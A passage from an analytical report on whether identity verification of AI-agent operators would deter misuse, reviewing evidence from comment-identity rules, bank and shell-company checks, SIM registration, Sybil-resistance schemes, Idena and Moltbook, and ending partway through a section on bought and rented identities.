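Other evidence points against real names. In *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020) analysed 45 million comments on the Huffington Post, a US news site that changed its rules twice. Until December 2013, users could easily switch pseudonyms. The site then made them authenticate their accounts, which gave them more lasting pseudonyms. In June 2014 it moved commenting to Facebook, where most people appear under their real names. Moore and colleagues measured the comments' cognitive complexity, a rough indicator of how carefully people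 reason. Complexity rose after the site introduced authentication and fell after the move to Facebook.

This suggests that a lasting pseudonym can do more good than a real name. But the middle phase also made users easier to trace, so the study doesn't show whether reputation or traceability helped. The switch to Facebook also changed the software and probably the audience. And a thoughtful comment isn't necessarily harmless, since a fraudster can reason carefully.

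A change at Naver comes closer to isolating the effect of reputation. In March 2020 the portal made every commenter's history public, so anyone who clicked on an account could see its recent comments and how many its owner had deleted. Naver accounts already required a verified phone number, so the change did not make people much more traceable. *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments* (Lee and Bang, 2021) compared 6,124 comments on Naver's business news with 6,602 on Daum's, from three months before the change to three months after. Relative to Daum's, Naver's comments became slightly more positive and about 0.6 words longer, from an average of roughly 12 words. Their quality did not measurably improve.

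Naver's own figures show a larger change. It deleted 63% fewer malicious comments in June than at the start of the year, while total comments fell by less than 1%, Bu reported in *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*. Naver credited the public histories with discouraging such comments. But it had also let users block individual commenters and upgraded its automatic filter in the same period, so the histories probably weren't the only cause.

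| Comparison | What changed or differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Kim, before and after the law | Traceability, or awareness of it | Smaller share of posts with swear words |
| Cho and Kwon, verifying and other sites | Traceability | More abuse on verifying sites |
| Cho and Kwon, social media and other logins | Visibility to readers and friends | Less abuse with social media logins |
| Moore and colleagues, first change | Lasting pseudonyms and traceability | More complex comments |
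| Moore and colleagues, second change | Visible real names | Less complex comments |
| Lee and Bang | Reputation | Longer, more positive comments of similar quality |

Some hostile people do not mind being named. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) studied comments on a German petition website and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. They argue that many such commenters believe they are defending a social norm, and that using their real names makes their anger more credible.

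Across eight studies with 8,434 participants in total, Bor and Petersen found that people who are hostile in online discussions are also hostile offline, and that the internet mainly makes their behaviour more visible, according to Asia Economy's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?*. These studies did not test an identity law. But people offline usually know who is insulting them, so if the same individuals are hostile there too, being identifiable is unlikely to restrain them much.

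Most verified-operator requirements resemble the Korean law, because they make operators traceable without naming them publicly. Some designs also deliberately weaken reputation. Hadfield and colleagues propose pairwise identifiers, which give an operator a different ID on each service. This prevents services from combining their records on an operator, unless the registry passes on complaints. Chan and colleagues' idea of attaching past incidents to an agent's ID would restore some of that reputation. The comment studies give a modest reason to include such a record, although it deters little if an operator can easily start again with a clean record.

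### From angry comments to planned misuse

A person who insults a politician at midnight is quite different from a person who sets up fifty agents to run refund scams. Identification might deter the scammer more or less than it deters the person posting insults, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

Verification may deter planned misuse more than the Korean results suggest if planners weigh the risk of punishment, as Becker's model assumes. Someone who spends a week preparing a fraud has time to do so, while an angry commenter may not think about punishment at all. Fraudsters also gain nothing from being named, whereas the petition commenters could be proud of what they wrote. A scam usually fails once the victim knows who is behind it and what they have done before.

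The Korean results may overstate how much real-name rules deter planned misuse, because people who plan misuse can also plan how to evade the rules. The Constitutional Court noted that a wrongdoer could enter someone else's name and registration number. Few people would go to that trouble for one insult, but for a fraudster it is routine work. Planners can also look for a service that doesn't check, much as property crime appeared to move to other streets in the Bogotá trial.

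The second argument seems stronger for professional fraud. Both arguments depend on planners responding to incentives, and an operator who earns a living from scams will usually lose less money by borrowing an identity or changing services than by quitting. This would change if borrowed identities became expensive or if every worthwhile target required an identity check.

But much misuse of agents is probably not professional. A small company might let its agent send more unsolicited messages than the law allows, or a customer might not bother to limit what an agent can buy and cancel. These operators have a reputation to protect and want to keep their accounts, much like the regular posters on the Korean portal. If they know complaints will reach them, they have a reason to supervise their agents better. The first premise is most plausible for them, although the comment studies support it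 only by analogy.

Some misuse is impulsive, such as telling an agent to harass a former partner. The Korean studies are a closer match for this kind of misuse, and they suggest that an identity check at sign-up, perhaps years earlier, does little to restrain someone acting on impulse. Reminding users that they can be traced, just before the agent starts sending messages, might do more. Cho and Kim's results are compatible with this, since the law seems to have worked partly by making existing members aware that they were traceable.

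Operators also have less control over their agents than commenters have over their comments. A commenter chooses every word, while an operator may give one instruction and learn only later that the agent sent 10,000 messages. Fear of being named can affect whether operators start an agent, what they allow it to do and how closely anyone watches it. The fear has no effect on the agent's behaviour after that, and it can't prevent harm that the operator didn't foresee.

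## Do gatekeepers really check? Evidence from banks, shell companies and SIM cards

A name on file can deter an operator only if it is the right name, so the second premise is that gatekeepers really check identities. Banks have had to do this for decades. To test whether they do, researchers posing as would-be customers have written to thousands of banks and firms that set up companies for clients.

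### What a bank is supposed to do

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes the international rules against money laundering, the practice of passing off criminal income as lawful. It cannot make law, but most countries have written its recommendations into their own laws. It evaluates each country about once a decade and publicly lists those with serious failings. Listed countries can lose access to foreign finance (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, *No Country for Dirty Money?*, 2025).

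When a small company applies for a bank account, the bank must first identify the company from its certificate of incorporation, by-laws and registered address. Then it must find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, and verify that person's identity from a certified copy of a passport or in person at a branch. But the holder of a genuine passport may be standing in for the real owner, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021). An AI company that scans an operator's passport has the same problem.

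The bank also has to judge how risky the customer is. Someone who arrives with a suitcase of cash may not be breaking any law, but the bank should ask where the money came from and demand stronger proof of identity. Once the account is open, the bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. Almost every country requires this, according to *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (2025). Practice differs a lot between countries. According to Nershi's *How strong are international standards in practice?* (2025), Swiss institutions investigate thoroughly before they report a customer, while American ones often report on a first impression. The bank keeps identity records so investigators can ask for them later.

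### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Firms called corporate service providers sell shell companies online for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. If the provider doesn't check the buyer's identity, the police will probably never learn it.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how often providers check customers' identities. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company, lower taxes and confidentiality. The emails asked which identity documents the consultants would have to supply. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider demanded a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID.

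Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity document. One told a customer whose profile suggested terrorist financing that it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

Findley and colleagues report a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers an untraceable company. The count was 7.8 in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens, so tax havens were the hardest places to buy one despite having the worst reputation. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an untraceable company. American incorporation services did worse than the providers of every listed country except Kenya. When an NPR journalist tried the same thing with one firm in Belize and one in Delaware, the Belize firm followed the identity rule and the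 Delaware firm asked no questions, according to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

Several of the countries that regulated these providers had near-perfect records, but the United States did not license them. Findley and colleagues also argue that checking can't be very expensive if providers in poor countries do it more often than those in rich ones. They blame the lower rate in rich countries on governments' unwillingness to enforce the rule.

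The emails also differed at random, which shows whether an obvious warning sign changed the answer. Low-risk customers came from countries such as Sweden and New Zealand. The corruption profile was a consultant on government procurement from a country such as Uzbekistan, and the terrorism profile worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and held the nationality of a country such as Yemen. Other customers offered to pay a premium for confidentiality. Outside the United States, where Findley and colleagues ran a separate experiment, the results were:

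| Customer | Providers that did not reply | Replies asking for no ID | Replies asking for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45% | 16% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 19% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 13% | 37% |
| Offer of extra payment | 50% | 12% | 28% |

Providers were less likely to answer suspicious customers, but those that did answer asked them for certified documents about as often as they asked other customers. Findley and colleagues say that providers who replied to the corruption profile were less likely to demand these documents. But the difference among providers that replied is only about two percentage points, and most of the drop the study measured comes from providers that never replied.

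Most of the providers that didn't reply were silent for reasons unrelated to risk. When Findley and colleagues sent them a harmless follow-up question, 91% of those outside the United States ignored that too. But risk did cause some of the silence. The researchers assigned the original emails at random, and the terrorism email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk one.

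The study stopped before any purchase, so a few providers might have asked for identity documents later. It still measures how providers would respond to a criminal looking for an easy seller, and most such criminals would find one within a dozen emails.

### Stricter rules, similar practice

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022) that the share of emails that led to an offer without any ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that received a fully compliant reply fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The list of providers had changed in the meantime, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but there is no sign of an improvement.

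The laws had become much stricter over the same period. Findley and colleagues measured this with an index of financial regulation in 61 jurisdictions, which scores only the written law. By 2015 even the lowest-scoring countries scored higher than most of the leading countries had in 1990. Countries with higher scores in 2010 had more compliant providers in the first experiment, but the scores accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. The United States had by far the most important gap between law and practice.

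They suggest this may be because the main reform of the decade, the public register of beneficial owners, accepts whatever an owner declares. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A register of AI agents in which operators type in their own names would have the same weakness.

Banks face much heavier regulation than sellers of shell companies, so they should be better at checking customers. To test them, Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up a dozen real companies in countries including New Zealand and Papua New Guinea, and sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks asking to open an account. They varied the company's home country, its stated turnover (from $500,000 to $30 million) and whether the email demanded secrecy. Banks answered 22.7% of the emails.

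Before seeing the results, 116 scholars of international political economy predicted that banks would react strongly to risk. The 2021 draft described the banks as "remarkably insensitive" to it. The published version, *Banking Bad?* (2025), describes them as moderately responsive, with small effects. Neither version found that banks answered richer customers differently.

Findley and colleagues explain this by what they call scripts. Bank staff follow a checklist that treats most applicants alike, so an applicant's risk or potential profit has little effect on how they respond. Banks were more likely to refuse or not reply to the riskiest companies, but they did not ask them for more proof. A uniform checklist stops anyone who has no passport to show, but it does little against a person who has paid somebody else to show one. In that case, a bank would need to ask more questions.

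Customers also learn where the checks begin. In 2019 the FATF recommended that cryptocurrency exchanges screen customers who make trades of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. In Nershi's sample of 150 million trades from 66 exchanges over two months in 2020, an abnormally large number fell just below the threshold on exchanges that used it. There was no such cluster on exchanges that had to screen every customer, or in countries that had not yet adopted the rule. After the British Virgin Islands introduced a threshold, trades $10 and $50 below it became more common there but not on unregulated exchanges.

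Screening required only a one-time upload of documents from these customers. Some were probably hiding from the police, and others may just have valued their privacy. The exchanges were supposed to notice the pattern and respond, but the cluster persisted. A rule that identified an agent's operator only for payments above some amount would be even easier to avoid, because an agent can split one payment into 200 with little effort.

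### Does the checking reduce crime?

A gatekeeper may check conscientiously and still have little effect on crime. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the lowest estimate, putting the effect of the whole anti-money-laundering system on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. According to its calculation, quoted in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (Marginal Revolution, 2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal income, which is 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times as much as the authorities recover.

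Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated. Nershi says nobody has produced a credible national estimate of money laundering, so the $3 trillion figure is very uncertain. Fracassi and colleagues cite estimates of the intercepted share ranging from 0.1% to 1.1%. In 2018 Europol's outgoing director, Rob Wainwright, said Europe's top 400 professional launderers had a "99 percent success rate", according to OCCRP's *Europol Director* (2018). That was his impression rather than a measurement, but nobody seems to think the intercepted share is large.

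The better objection is that money seized is the wrong measure. Fracassi and colleagues point out that it leaves out any crime the rules deter, and any costs the rules add by forcing criminals into more complicated schemes. Suppose criminals would earn $3.75 trillion a year without the rules, and the rules deter a fifth of that. Criminals would then earn $3 trillion, and if the authorities seized $3 billion, Pol's figure would still be 0.1%. Yet the rules would have prevented $750 billion in criminal earnings, 250 times the amount seized.

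This shows that Pol's figure can't settle whether the rules deter crime, but it doesn't show that they deter a fifth of it, or any. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models one reason to doubt that they do: criminals can often spend or invest dirty money directly. The less they need to launder, the less a bank's checks should discourage the original crime.

Fracassi and colleagues studied how FATF evaluations affect crime by comparing countries after an evaluation with countries that were not undergoing one. The FATF schedules evaluations years ahead, so when a country is evaluated should have little to do with its crime rate. Detected money laundering cases rose by 31%, but over four years they found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud.

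They warn against treating this as proof of failure, because crime data are noisy, better detection can itself raise recorded crime, and four years may be too short. Still, the results would be the same if the system helped investigators catch launderers but deterred few criminals, as Nagin's review of policing would suggest.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement affects criminals' behaviour. Fracassi and colleagues cite research on Colombia, where criminal entities deposited less in banks after enforcement increased. But stricter rules may also move laundering elsewhere. In *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) found that after Caribbean financial havens tightened their rules, business activity increased in American counties with financial links to those havens, especially among small firms, in sectors prone to laundering and in areas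 with a lot of drug trafficking. The most likely explanation is that launderers opened front companies at home. A later summary, RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, adds real estate as another destination.

All these results concern the whole anti-money-laundering system, of which identity checks are one part. The system fails if the police never read a bank's report, even if the bank identified the customer correctly.

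### SIM cards

Many governments also require people to register prepaid SIM cards in their own names, usually to make scam texts and extortion calls traceable. The gatekeeper here may be a phone company's website or a shop that sells hundreds of cards a week.

The Philippines passed a SIM registration law in October 2022 after a wave of scam texts. Phone companies cut off unregistered cards in mid-2023, but scam messages continued. In September 2023, the National Bureau of Investigation told a Senate hearing that its staff had registered a SIM card with an ID showing a monkey's face. This is clear evidence that cards could be registered without an effective ID check, but the continued scams don't prove that the law had no effect.

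Mexico has introduced three schemes to register mobile users. It opened the first in 2009 and abandoned it within about three years, with little evidence that it had reduced extortion or kidnapping. Congress created the second, which included biometric data, in 2021, and the Supreme Court struck it down the following year. The third, which links each line to its holder's official identity, began in January 2026.

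Neither country's experience is a sound evaluation. Both applied their rules nationwide, which left no comparable group of unregistered users, and people who switch to foreign numbers or messaging apps drop out of the phone companies' records. In 2016 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, said there was no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. Its members pay for registration and would probably be glad to avoid it, but supporters of these laws have not produced a convincing study showing that they reduce crime. Registration might still make fake online accounts more expensive, a narrower claim that is easier to test.

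### What gives a gatekeeper reason to check

A gatekeeper pays for each check and loses some honest customers who find it a nuisance, while other people bear most of the harm if it lets a criminal in. Bankers get bonuses and promotions for bringing in business, but may lose their jobs for letting in the wrong customer. Findley and colleagues cite a British regulator's survey in which more than half of banks had failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customers were "very nice".

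Threats of punishment work better when people believe them. In the American part of the shell-company experiment, some emails mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforces disclosure. This reduced the share of emails that drew an offer without any ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. Outside the US, mentioning the FATF and possible penalties made no significant difference. Findley and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the rule isn't the problem, and that American providers take the IRS more seriously than foreign providers take the FATF.

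Inspection has a large effect on governments, at least while it lasts. Fracassi and colleagues found that over 85% of the improvement in countries' compliance comes during the three years of an evaluation, and less than 15% in the roughly seven years before the next one. They also cite research suggesting that banks relax their checks when profits decline, and then take on more criminal clients. In the bank experiment, the revenue promised by a single customer made no difference, so financial pressure probably acts more through budgets and targets set higher up than through the employee who answers the email.

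Fines on banks have reached billions of dollars, but regulators need staff to impose them. Corwell (2026), in *The Money Laundering Surge*, reports that anti-money-laundering penalties declined in 2025, especially in the United States, as regulators cut staff and governments deregulated. Corwell works for Kroll, which sells compliance advice. Strong enforcement also raises costs for customers. *Clean Money, High Costs?* reports that laundering risk adds more to the cost of cross-border payments in advanced economies with strict enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

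A rough calculation shows that the fine needed to make checking worthwhile for a gatekeeper depends heavily on how often the regulator discovers harmful operators. Suppose a platform earns $50 a year from each operator of an AI agent, a check costs $5, and one honest applicant in ten gives up because of it. Checking then costs the platform about $10 per applicant. If one applicant in 1,000 would do serious harm, and the check would stop all of them, the platform spends about $10,000 for each harmful operator it keeps out. If the regulator discovers only 5% of the harmful operators that a platform admits without checks, the fine for each one discovered must exceed $200,000 before checking saves the platform money. If the regulator discovers half, the fine must exceed only $20,000. Both fines would need to be larger if the check stopped only some of the harmful applicants.

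Regulators could raise the odds of discovery with the method that Findley and colleagues used. They could send test operators to apply for accounts with AI companies and platforms, some with missing documents and some with another person's passport, and count how many are accepted. A gatekeeper that can't tell a test from a real application has a reason to check every applicant. The researchers estimated that the shell-company experiment took up only three to five minutes of each provider's time per email.

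## One person, many identities: can verification make identities scarce?

The third premise is that verification makes a second identity much harder to get than the first, so that an operator loses something when a service bans them. If the credential is easy to get again, a service can check every applicant and still readmit a banned operator under a new name the same day. An email address proves little for this reason, since anyone can open another in a minute.

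### Why one party can always pose as many

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to pose as separate parties. The classic analysis, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), concerns networks where computers store copies of a file with several strangers in case one of them is dishonest. The extra copies give no protection if all the strangers are really one machine.

A computer on such a network receives only messages. To find out whether two identities belong to different parties, it can consult a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or let identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones. Douceur showed that testing and vouching both fail in a large network without an authority.

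A test must require something that one party couldn't do for two identities at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. It must also be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's computing power can pass as a thousand participants. The tests must all happen at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can take them one after another for an unlimited number of identities.

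Vouching has a different weakness. If five existing members must vouch for each new one, an attacker may have to spend a lot to obtain the first five identities, but can then use them to vouch for any number of invented ones at no further cost.

This is a good argument for having some authority check identities. The hardest part is ensuring that each party gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for the authority to do this.

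### What free names cost newcomers

Many online services let people change names freely. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the harm this does. One of its examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to other groups.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. They can see the history of the other player's current name, but not who is behind it. The payoffs are:

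| | Other player cooperates | Other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 each | −1 for you, 2 for the other |
| You cheat | 2 for you, −1 for the other | 0 each |

If names are permanent, a simple rule deters cheating: cooperate with everyone except a player who broke the rule in the last round. A player who cheats gains 1 in that round (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 in the next (−1 instead of 1), when they must cooperate while their partner cheats. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only for players who will probably have left by the next round.

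If names are free, the cheat collects 2, drops the name and returns as a newcomer, which Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call whitewashing. The cheat escapes punishment as long as players treat newcomers well. Established players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's version, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players cheat them just often enough that the loss from starting again cancels the gain from cheating.

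The cost depends on turnover. If a share α of players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to

$$V = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

With 10% turnover, established players have to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time, and the average payoff is about 0.95. With 25% turnover, the average payoff falls to about 0.86. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. The average loss is modest, but it falls first on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. The loss would be larger on a service for AI agents if operators constantly opened and abandoned accounts. On such a service, the dues might be a low message limit for new agents or a delay before they can withdraw money.

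Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one pseudonym per community. Nobody in the community needs to know the person's name, but the person can't escape a bad record by getting a second pseudonym. People could still use throwaway names, but others would distrust anyone using one, so honest people would have a reason to take the permanent kind. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes, provided the intermediary can recognise someone who has asked before.

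### Five sources of scarcity

Services have several ways to recognise a returning person, or at least to make returning expensive:

| Method | What is scarce | Who it can exclude | How one party still gets many identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Money | People for whom the fee is a lot | Pays again whenever an identity earns more than it costs |
| Phone number | Numbers that phone companies issue | People without their own phone | Registers many SIM cards |
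| Government document | Official records | People without papers, sometimes foreigners | Uses forged or borrowed documents |
| Vouching | Goodwill of existing members | People who know no members | Has its own accepted identities vouch for new ones |
| Biometric scan | Human bodies | People who can't reach a scanner or don't want a scan | Fools the scanner, or pays people to be scanned |

A fee is the simplest of these, but it is a poor way to stop people who make money from misuse. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and rejoining keeps the poor out. Similarly, if an operator's agent earns $400 from refund scams before each ban, a $20 fee takes only 5% of the proceeds, while many honest people would rather not pay it. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research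 Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer from the identity project World says that fees alone cannot limit each person to one identity, but that ticket sales need both a fee and proof of a unique human. World sells that proof, but the engineer's point about fees is sound.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists phone numbers, credit cards and selfie checks among defences that often fail against capable AI, exclude people or invade privacy. How scarce phone numbers are depends on the phone company, as the SIM card registered with a monkey's photo in the Philippines showed.

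Official documents make identities scarcer, because most people have few of them. The gatekeeper still has to record which documents it has seen and limit the use of each one. OpenAI's original rule let one ID verify an organisation every 90 days, so a single person could have verified about four a year. People may also present documents that aren't theirs. Selfie checks are meant to catch this, but AI can now fake them, so Adler and colleagues want standards bodies to reconsider how far they trust these checks.

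Some blockchain projects have tried to avoid relying on governments. Proof of Humanity requires applicants to provide a video, a deposit and the support of an existing member (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024, *Compressed to 0*). Any member then has several days to challenge the application, and a successful challenger takes the deposit. The reward gives members a reason to look for fakes, which they lack in Douceur's model of vouching. Participants have still been accused of running several identities.

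Iris and face scans come closest to limiting each person to one identity, because a person has only one face and one pair of irises. But a leaked iris scan can't be replaced, and World says in its own white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, that determined attackers may fool its scanner.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a modern version of the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Adler and colleagues require an issuer to give each eligible person at most one credential. They also require that the holder appear to each service under a different pseudonym, and that nobody be able to link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer combine their data. A state could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. The design relied on AI being unable, in 2024, to pass as a person offline or to break the best cryptography.

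A service learns only that an issuer it trusts has accepted the holder as a real person, and whether the holder's credential has already opened an account there. This is enough for the service to limit each person to one account, cap how much each person does, and keep out anyone it has banned.

However, the privacy rule also limits each ban to one service. A marketplace can exclude an operator permanently, but the operator can start with a clean record at each of 200 others. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a group of forums could count as a single community, so that a person excluded from one could be excluded from all. Adler and colleagues' second requirement prevents separate services from doing this.

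The limit also applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that people who distrust governments or iris scanners have a choice, but a service that accepts credentials from five issuers could admit the same person five times. Five accounts is still far fewer than the number of email addresses a person can open. Adler and colleagues claim only that wrongdoers would struggle to get many credentials, and they list robustness to attack and error among the problems that designers still have to manage.

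### Idena: unique people under other people's control

Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, largely solved the problem of uniqueness, giving researchers a rare chance to observe what happened next. Every one to three weeks, members worldwide took a test at the same time, with two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. No software of the period could do this reliably, though today's models probably could. Hardly anyone could take the test for two accounts at once. Douceur's argument calls for this kind of simultaneous test, and Idena used human attention as the scarce resource.

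Members earned tokens for passing, and a fifth of those tokens stayed locked in the account. This made accounts hard to sell, because the seller could still withdraw the locked tokens after the sale, and doing so ended the account's verified status.

So operators hired people instead of buying their accounts. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team that more than 500 people were taking the tests for pay or finding others to do so. The operators held the secret keys to the accounts and collected the tokens. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median reward at $14 for about 15 minutes of work, or $56 an hour. Median wages were about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another operator ran over 1,400 accounts, so an operator could pay several times the local wage and keep most of the reward.

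Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts that people ran on their own fell from 62% to 27% of the network, while accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%. Ohlhaver and colleagues traced all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 delegated accounts to 23 operators. By May 2022, these operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

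The evidence that outsiders controlled these accounts is strong, since the public ledger shows the accounts transacting in lockstep and sending their earnings to the same place. Ohlhaver and colleagues also call the account holders "puppets" who did not understand what they had given up, but this is harder to prove. They infer it partly from the absence of complaints and of any advertised service for managing keys, though two operators with about 14% of the accounts admitted paying people. Some members may have been happy to let someone else handle the technical work. This difference hardly matters for a ban or a per-person limit, because the operator has hundreds of identities either way. One of the three researchers founded Idena and two hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

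The requirement still limited the operators. Of the network's roughly 15,000 accounts, the 23 operators controlled about 260 each, and every account needed a real person to keep retaking the test. If accounts had required only a free email address, an attacker could have created millions. Idena made identities scarce, but people in poor countries could supply them cheaply, and even a $2 reward was enough to keep the business going.

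### Why agents need a cap as well

Proof that a person is unique does much less to make identities scarce when that person can run thousands of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proof-of-personhood schemes do not carry over to agents, because operators can copy agents at almost no cost. It suggests that a new test of uniqueness might use a fingerprint of the AI model, a statement from the operator or a deposit. A fingerprint alone would not help much, because thousands of unrelated customers use the same model. The more practical approach is to count people and limit what each person's agents may do.

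Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no such limit. In early 2026 the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. It listed 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short program, and people could post while pretending to be agents.

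The average of 88 probably exaggerates how many agents people used. Registering an agent took one automated request, and a human was supposed to confirm the agent afterwards by email and a post on X. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues found in *Form Without Function* (2026) that about 121,000 agents wrote posts over 40 days, 8% of the number Wiz reported. Most of the rest may have been names that nobody used.

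The number of owners may also be too high, because one person can have several X accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 owner accounts and found that 31% had no followers, which suggests that people created many of them just for Moltbook. It also found that 31% of agents belonged to groups with nearly identical names, including 167 called "coalition_node" with different endings. Similar names are weak evidence that one person runs several agents, since strangers could easily choose the same name, such as "Gpt". *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for a wider range of signs, such as duplicate posts, matching activity times and agents that replied to themselves, and found at least one in 13.7% of 27,270 agents.

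A cap of ten agents per owner would have limited 17,000 owners to 170,000 agents. But someone with 20 X accounts could still have registered 200 agents, so the cap needs to be tied to an identity that is harder to multiply than an X account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents' behaviour changed immediately when Moltbook introduced rate limits, whereas agents ignored advice such as "stay on topic". However, a limit on each agent doesn't stop an operator from registering more agents.

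### Setting and enforcing the cap

Suppose a platform allows each verified person 500 messages a day across all their agents. An operator who wants to send a million a day would need 2,000 verified people, or 20,000 if the cap were 50. A lower cap makes an attack more expensive but also restricts more honest users. A cap on the number of agents is weaker than a cap on messages, because one busy agent can send as many messages as ten less active ones.

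A retailer might need 5,000 agents to answer its customers, so a platform would have to let companies run more agents than individuals. An attacker could then set up companies instead of recruiting people, and the experiments with shell companies suggest this would not be difficult.

AgentKit, from the cryptocurrency project World, co-founded by Sam Altman, is a working scheme for counting people across agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes it as a way for verified people to delegate their World ID to agents. The operator first has an iris scan at a device called the Orb to check that they are unique, then registers a digital wallet in a public directory, the AgentBook. The agent uses that wallet to show a website that a real person is behind it. The website does not learn who the person is, according to Browserbase, which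 offers the scheme to users of its cloud browsers. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce* reports that the website can still block users it suspects of acting in bad faith. Operators can now link common agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, according to Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit*.

The search company Exa uses the scheme to limit each verified person to 100 free requests a month across all the agents they back, so someone with 50 agents gets no more than someone with one. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that the agent starts paying after the hundredth request, and that customers with an ordinary Exa account key bypass the scheme. This is a sensible way to ration a free trial, but it doesn't limit what a paying operator can do. To limit harm, a service would have to refuse the extra requests or ask for more information about the operator.

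AgentKit requires only one Orb scan, whereas Idena's members had to prove themselves again every few weeks. Even with those repeated checks, operators took control of at least 40% of Idena's accounts. A person who has passed the Orb scan could link a wallet that belongs to somebody else's agent, and a website would have no obvious way to tell.

Idena partly addressed shared control from March 2021 by letting a pool run one computer for all its accounts, instead of one for each, in exchange for having only one vote. This saved operators money, and many accepted, which made the pools visible. By May 2022 the larger pools had 61% of the accounts but 2.4% of the votes. The savings also made pools more profitable, so they grew faster.

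A platform for agents could offer a similar bargain, with cheaper access for operators who declare that their agents belong together and accept a shared cap. Honest businesses would probably accept, but fraudsters are less likely to. Idena did not punish operators for running pools, whereas an operator who expects a ban has a strong reason to keep the accounts looking separate.

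## Bought, rented and stolen identities

On Idena, operators gained control of thousands of accounts by paying real people to take the test. A verified-operator requirement can fail in the same way. An identity check shows who presented the passport, but it doesn't establish the fourth premise, that the same person controls the agent afterwards. An operator can buy an account that someone else has verified, pay a person to pass the check (identity rental), or break into a verified person's account (account takeover). Sellers advertise all three, and their prices give a rough measure of how much each kind of check hinders an operator.

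### The price of a phone check

Most platforms text new users a code to confirm that a person with a phone is opening the account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards charge a small fee to receive the code on a customer's behalf. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed a year of these fees in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), and they publish current fees as the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index.

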